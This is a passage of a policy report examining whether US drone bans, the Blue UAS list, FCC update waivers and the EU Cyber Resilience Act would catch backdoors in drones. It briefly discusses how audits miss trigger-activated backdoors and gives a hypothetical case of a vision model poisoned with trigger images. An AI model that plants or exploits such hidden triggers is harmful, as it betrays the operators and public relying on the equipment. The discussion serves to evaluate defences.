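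The FCC has since opened several ways off the list. The FCC (2026) set out the position in July:

| Exemption | What qualifies a drone | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Blue UAS | A place on the Pentagon's list of approved drones and components | 1 January 2028 |
| Buy American | Manufacture in the United States, with more than 65% of component costs domestic | 1 January 2028 |
| Conditional Approval | Government vetting and a plan to move production to the United States | None, as long as the company keeps to the plan |
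| Toy drones | Meeting the government's definition of a toy | None given |

By then 15 companies had Conditional Approvals for drones or drone parts, including firms from Austria, Switzerland and Hungary. DJI and Autel equipment has its own entry on the Covered List, with no exceptions.

The Buy American test is a poor check for backdoors because it weighs parts by cost. If $7,000 of a drone's $10,000 in parts is American, the drone is 70% American and passes, even if its flight computer and camera are foreign. A dollar spent on a motor counts as much as a dollar spent on the flight computer, and free software doesn't count at all.

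A rule based on where a drone is made also depends on companies being honest about its origin. In July 2026 the FCC began its first case against a drone company for trying to evade the rules, accusing Odyssey Robot of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. Engadget's *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* lists nine more companies whose products the agency wants to ban because it suspects they sell DJI drones and cameras in new casings.

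A newer FCC rule applies to the parts inside a product. Since 13 October 2026 the agency has refused to authorise certain devices with "logic-bearing" hardware from companies named on the Covered List. Within about a week it had blocked two products with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. There is no central list of the companies whose parts would trigger the ban, according to the same alert. The rule could presumably block an American drone with a DJI flight controller, but it doesn't cover parts from foreign companies that aren't named on the Covered List.

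### What does a place on the Blue UAS list show?

The Blue UAS list is the only American exemption based on a publicly described security test. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit launched the programme in 2020, after Congress prohibited the military from using certain foreign-made drones (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The Defense Contract Management Agency now maintains the list, which covers components and software as well as whole aircraft.

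To approve a drone, assessors first confirm that it complies with three defence laws, including the American Security Drone Act, that ban drones and critical components from certain countries. They also examine its hardware and cybersecurity, partly through penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in. The Pentagon's summary, included in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026), describes the approved products as "validated as cyber secure".

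That is a strong claim to make without published results. Penetration testing is a good way to find an open command shell or a fixed password, but like other audits, it can easily miss a backdoor that waits for a trigger. Testers would have a better chance if they had the source code and several weeks, as the attackers did in DARPA's HACMS programme. The summary omits how long the tests last and whether testers receive source code or model weights.

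The Pentagon also wants to protect the American drone industry. In January 2026 it found that drones on the Blue list posed no unacceptable risk, but it still set an end date for their exemption so that officials could reassess whether importing them weakened that industry. Conditional Approvals serve a similar aim, since a company can lose its approval by failing to move a factory to the United States. A domestic industry may be useful in a war, and it would keep update servers and signing keys out of a rival's reach, but moving a factory does not remove a backdoor from the code.

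### Can drones already sold still get updates?

Foreign-made drones that the FCC authorised before the December 2025 listing can receive software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029. Shortly before the listing, the FCC had barred makers of covered equipment from modifying products it had already authorised. Once drones were listed, this rule would have unintentionally blocked even security patches.

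The agency issued a waiver in January 2026 and extended it in May. It now covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including patches for vulnerabilities and changes that keep a drone working with new operating systems, according to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026). As worded, it covers all foreign-made drones authorised before the listing, which appears to include DJI's. The office that issued the waiver plans to recommend that the FCC consider making it permanent.

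The waiver is sensible, because an unpatched drone can be attacked by anyone who learns of its flaws. But the officials who wanted foreign drones on the list had warned that a foreign government could make a manufacturer change the drones' behaviour through a remote update. This remains possible for every drone already in use. Minor changes generally need no filing with the FCC. Larger ones need test results, but the FCC's authorisation rules mainly concern how a device transmits, so the agency would be unlikely to find a backdoor in an update.

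The government could have required an independent laboratory to examine each update, or helped fire departments and other large users test updates on a few drones first. Either would have been slower and more expensive than the waiver, but would have addressed the officials' argument more directly than a ban on new models.

The waiver doesn't cover new hardware, so a manufacturer might need special permission to add a security chip to an authorised drone. In October 2026, the FCC allowed a hardware change to a covered robotics product for the first time.

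### The lawsuits and the next round of bans

DJI has had one partial success in court, in a case about a different list. The Pentagon lists companies that it says support the Chinese military. It cannot sign contracts with them, and a wider ban on buying their products through third parties takes effect in 2027. DJI says it is "neither owned nor controlled by the Chinese military" and sued to get off the list.

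*Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 a federal appeals court told a lower court to reconsider DJI's challenge to its blacklisting. The appeals judges found no reason in the public record to believe that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. They rejected DJI's other arguments, including its complaint about due process, and said the lower court could look at classified evidence. DJI stays on the list in the meantime. The case concerns military ties, so even a complete victory for DJI would not settle whether its drones are safe.

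Companies have also challenged the FCC's listing, which was still in force in late October 2026. The agency says it can withdraw authorisations it has already given, and has done so for some DJI and Autel products. Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, disputes that power in a separate case. At a hearing in October, the judges did not seem persuaded by the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

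A ruling in the FCC's favour would help it with two proposals from July 2026. One would stop the import and marketing of certain drones and related equipment that the FCC authorised before the listing. The other would do the same for foreign drones it calls "military-grade". These would include any drone that has a thermal camera, can fly as part of a swarm or weighs 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more. Under the second proposal, people who already own such drones could keep flying them.

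### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It applies equally to Chinese and German drones. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to design products securely, keep an SBOM and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

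The duty to report serious problems has applied since 11 September 2026, and it also covers products that were already on the market. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability that somebody is actively exploiting, or a severe incident that affects the security of its product:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
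| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on an incident | One month after the fuller notification |

The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. One example of a severe incident in the act's preamble is malicious code in the channel that delivers security updates, which closely matches what newspapers reported at Quantum Systems.

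The act excludes products certified under the EU's aviation safety law. These include large drones that carry people and other drones that need a type certificate, but not ordinary camera drones, which are sold with a CE mark and no such certificate. The act also excludes products that companies develop or modify exclusively for defence or national security. This exclusion probably covers the Bundeswehr's Falke drones but not the Trinity Pro, a survey drone that uses a civilian version of the same ground software. If the October 2026 attack affected that version, Quantum Systems would probably have had to report the attack.

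The defence exclusion is a large gap, because military drones are the most likely targets for foreign sabotage. Armed forces can write similar duties into their contracts, but contracts are often secret, and one army may not hear about a problem another has found.

The law mostly doesn't apply to volunteers who publish open-source software without making money from it, and organisations that support such projects have lighter duties. A company that sells a drone running PX4 or ArduPilot has to check the components it uses and is responsible for the finished product.

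The act could significantly reduce ordinary vulnerabilities. From December 2027, manufacturers must sell products in a secure default configuration and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A company would find it hard to justify a drone with an open command shell or a password shared by sixteen models.

The law is weaker against a deliberate backdoor. For most products, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance. A company that had planted a backdoor on a government's orders could sign the declaration without disclosing it, and would probably fear that government more than a fine. The 24-hour deadline also starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of a problem, so an intruder could go unnoticed for six months before it starts.

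### Is the country of origin a good guide?

American officials base their case mainly on what foreign governments could make companies do. In the December 2025 determination, they argue that "certain legal regimes" can compel companies to hand over live flight data and images, or to send an update that changes how a drone behaves. They also warn that a foreign state could disable fleets used by American public-safety agencies.

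China's laws partly support this argument. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Rules from 2021 require companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the government within two days of discovering them, which could give state hackers time to exploit the flaws before a patch is ready. Neither mentions planting backdoors in drones, but a Chinese company would have little chance of overturning a secret order in court.

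DJI answers that no one has publicly documented a backdoor in its products. It also points to its audits and to a local data mode, which cuts the flight app's connection to the internet. When the FCC listed foreign drones, a DJI spokesperson complained that the government had released no information about the evidence it used (TechSpot, 2025). The determination behind the listing does not describe any discovered backdoor, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that it does not specifically mention DJI or Autel. Classified evidence may exist, but the public cannot assess it.

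DJI's local data mode helps prevent leaks. An operator who flies over a power station can keep the images off DJI's servers and use a network monitor to check that the app sends nothing. But the mode is DJI software, and the operator eventually has to go online to install an update. The mode also offers little protection against a hidden function that is already on the aircraft and needs no connection.

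Many skilled people have taken DJI's products apart, and no one has publicly documented a backdoor. This is decent evidence that DJI does not routinely sabotage its customers. It is much weaker evidence of how DJI would act in a crisis, because its firmware could stay clean until the Chinese government ordered a backdoor.

For this reason, a country's armed forces and emergency services have good grounds to avoid depending on one manufacturer in a rival state, even if its products contain no backdoors. This is a much weaker reason for banning drones from every foreign country. Chinese law doesn't bind a drone maker in Norway, and the determination's discussion of legal compulsion covers only "certain" foreign countries. Morrison Foerster describes the bans as neutral between countries as written, but widely understood to target China.

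Any government can put pressure on companies within its reach, so a buyer in another country could reasonably worry about an American drone for the same reason. A buyer can learn from a drone's origin which government could give the manufacturer secret orders, but little about how well the manufacturer protects its signing key.

### Two cases that test the rules

Suppose an American company builds drones in Ohio, mostly from American parts, and sells them to police forces. Intruders break into its update server and signing system, add a backdoor to a genuine update and sign it. Every American origin rule would still permit these drones. Being on the Blue list would help only if the original assessment had led the company to protect its servers better, or if somebody tested the update before the police installed it.

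The Cyber Resilience Act would help more if the company also sold its drones in Europe. The company would have to protect its update process starting in December 2027, and it would have to report the attack within a day of discovering it. If 30 customers a day were installing the update, 30 more would install it before a warning sent one day after the discovery, and 420 more before a warning sent after two weeks. However, the act sets no deadline in hours for telling customers, and it would not undo installations made before the discovery.

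In another case, the same company downloads a vision network trained on images of unknown origin, a few hundred of which contained a trigger, and adapts it to recognise people on the ground. The Covered List includes software associated with foreign-made components, but the FCC's definition doesn't explain where a trained model is "produced". It could be where the photographer took the pictures, where contractors labelled them, where the network was first trained or where the company adapted it in Ohio. A free model also adds nothing to the total under the cost test.

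| Rule | What it checks | Backdoored update from the Ohio company | Model trained on unknown data |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Security Drone Act | Nationality and control of the maker | Not caught | Not caught |
| Section 1709 | Equipment from particular makers | Not caught | Not caught |
| FCC Covered List | Place of production | Not caught | Probably not caught |
| FCC component rule | Who made certain hardware | Not caught | Not caught |
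| Blue UAS list | Origin and a security assessment | Caught only if someone retests after the update | Caught only if testers find the trigger |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker's security practices | Not blocked, but the maker must report it | An SBOM may name the model, but not its training images |

To address backdoors in the drone's model, a rule would have to require a record of the dataset and let an inspector examine the data and the weights. Both measures would help far more than knowing where the drone was assembled.

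### What have the rules caught, and what do they cost?

The FCC's published enforcement cases concern a false claim of American manufacture, suspected rebranding and chips from a banned company. None involves a discovered backdoor. No drone ban or approved list is known to have helped anyone find the xz backdoor, the fixed password in DJI's drones or the malicious file at Quantum Systems.

It is hard to tell whether a ban has prevented an attack, because nobody would know if a drone it kept out would later have received a malicious update. The rules have probably reduced the number of Chinese drones in the American government, which leaves a foreign saboteur with fewer targets there. But if agencies replace them with drones from one or two domestic suppliers, a single break-in at a supplier could affect most of the new fleet.

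In a July 2026 fact sheet, the FCC (2026) said that more than $4 billion had gone to American drone companies and related manufacturers since the listing, creating thousands of jobs. It did not estimate how much of this would have happened without the listing, and military demand for drones was growing at the same time. The investment also doesn't show that the new drones are more secure.

The agency gave no comparable estimate of the cost to users. Users lose access to new foreign models unless the government exempts them, and a company that has trained its pilots and built its software around one brand has to start again when its old model goes out of production. DJI says it has lost business deals because it is on the Pentagon's separate list.

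The "military-grade" proposal could be harder on users, because it would also remove models that are now on sale. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, objects that thermal cameras, laser scanners, docking stations and crop sprayers are everyday equipment for fire departments, rescue teams, surveyors and farmers. Fewer than 3,000 people and organisations had commented by the day before the 2 September deadline, although the United States has nearly half a million certified drone pilots, according to DroneXL's *FCC Drone Deadline Is Tomorrow. Fewer Than 3,000 Comments Are In* (2026). The proposal exempts drones bought for the federal government's use, but a city fire department that needs a new thermal drone would have to find one that is American-made or exempt.
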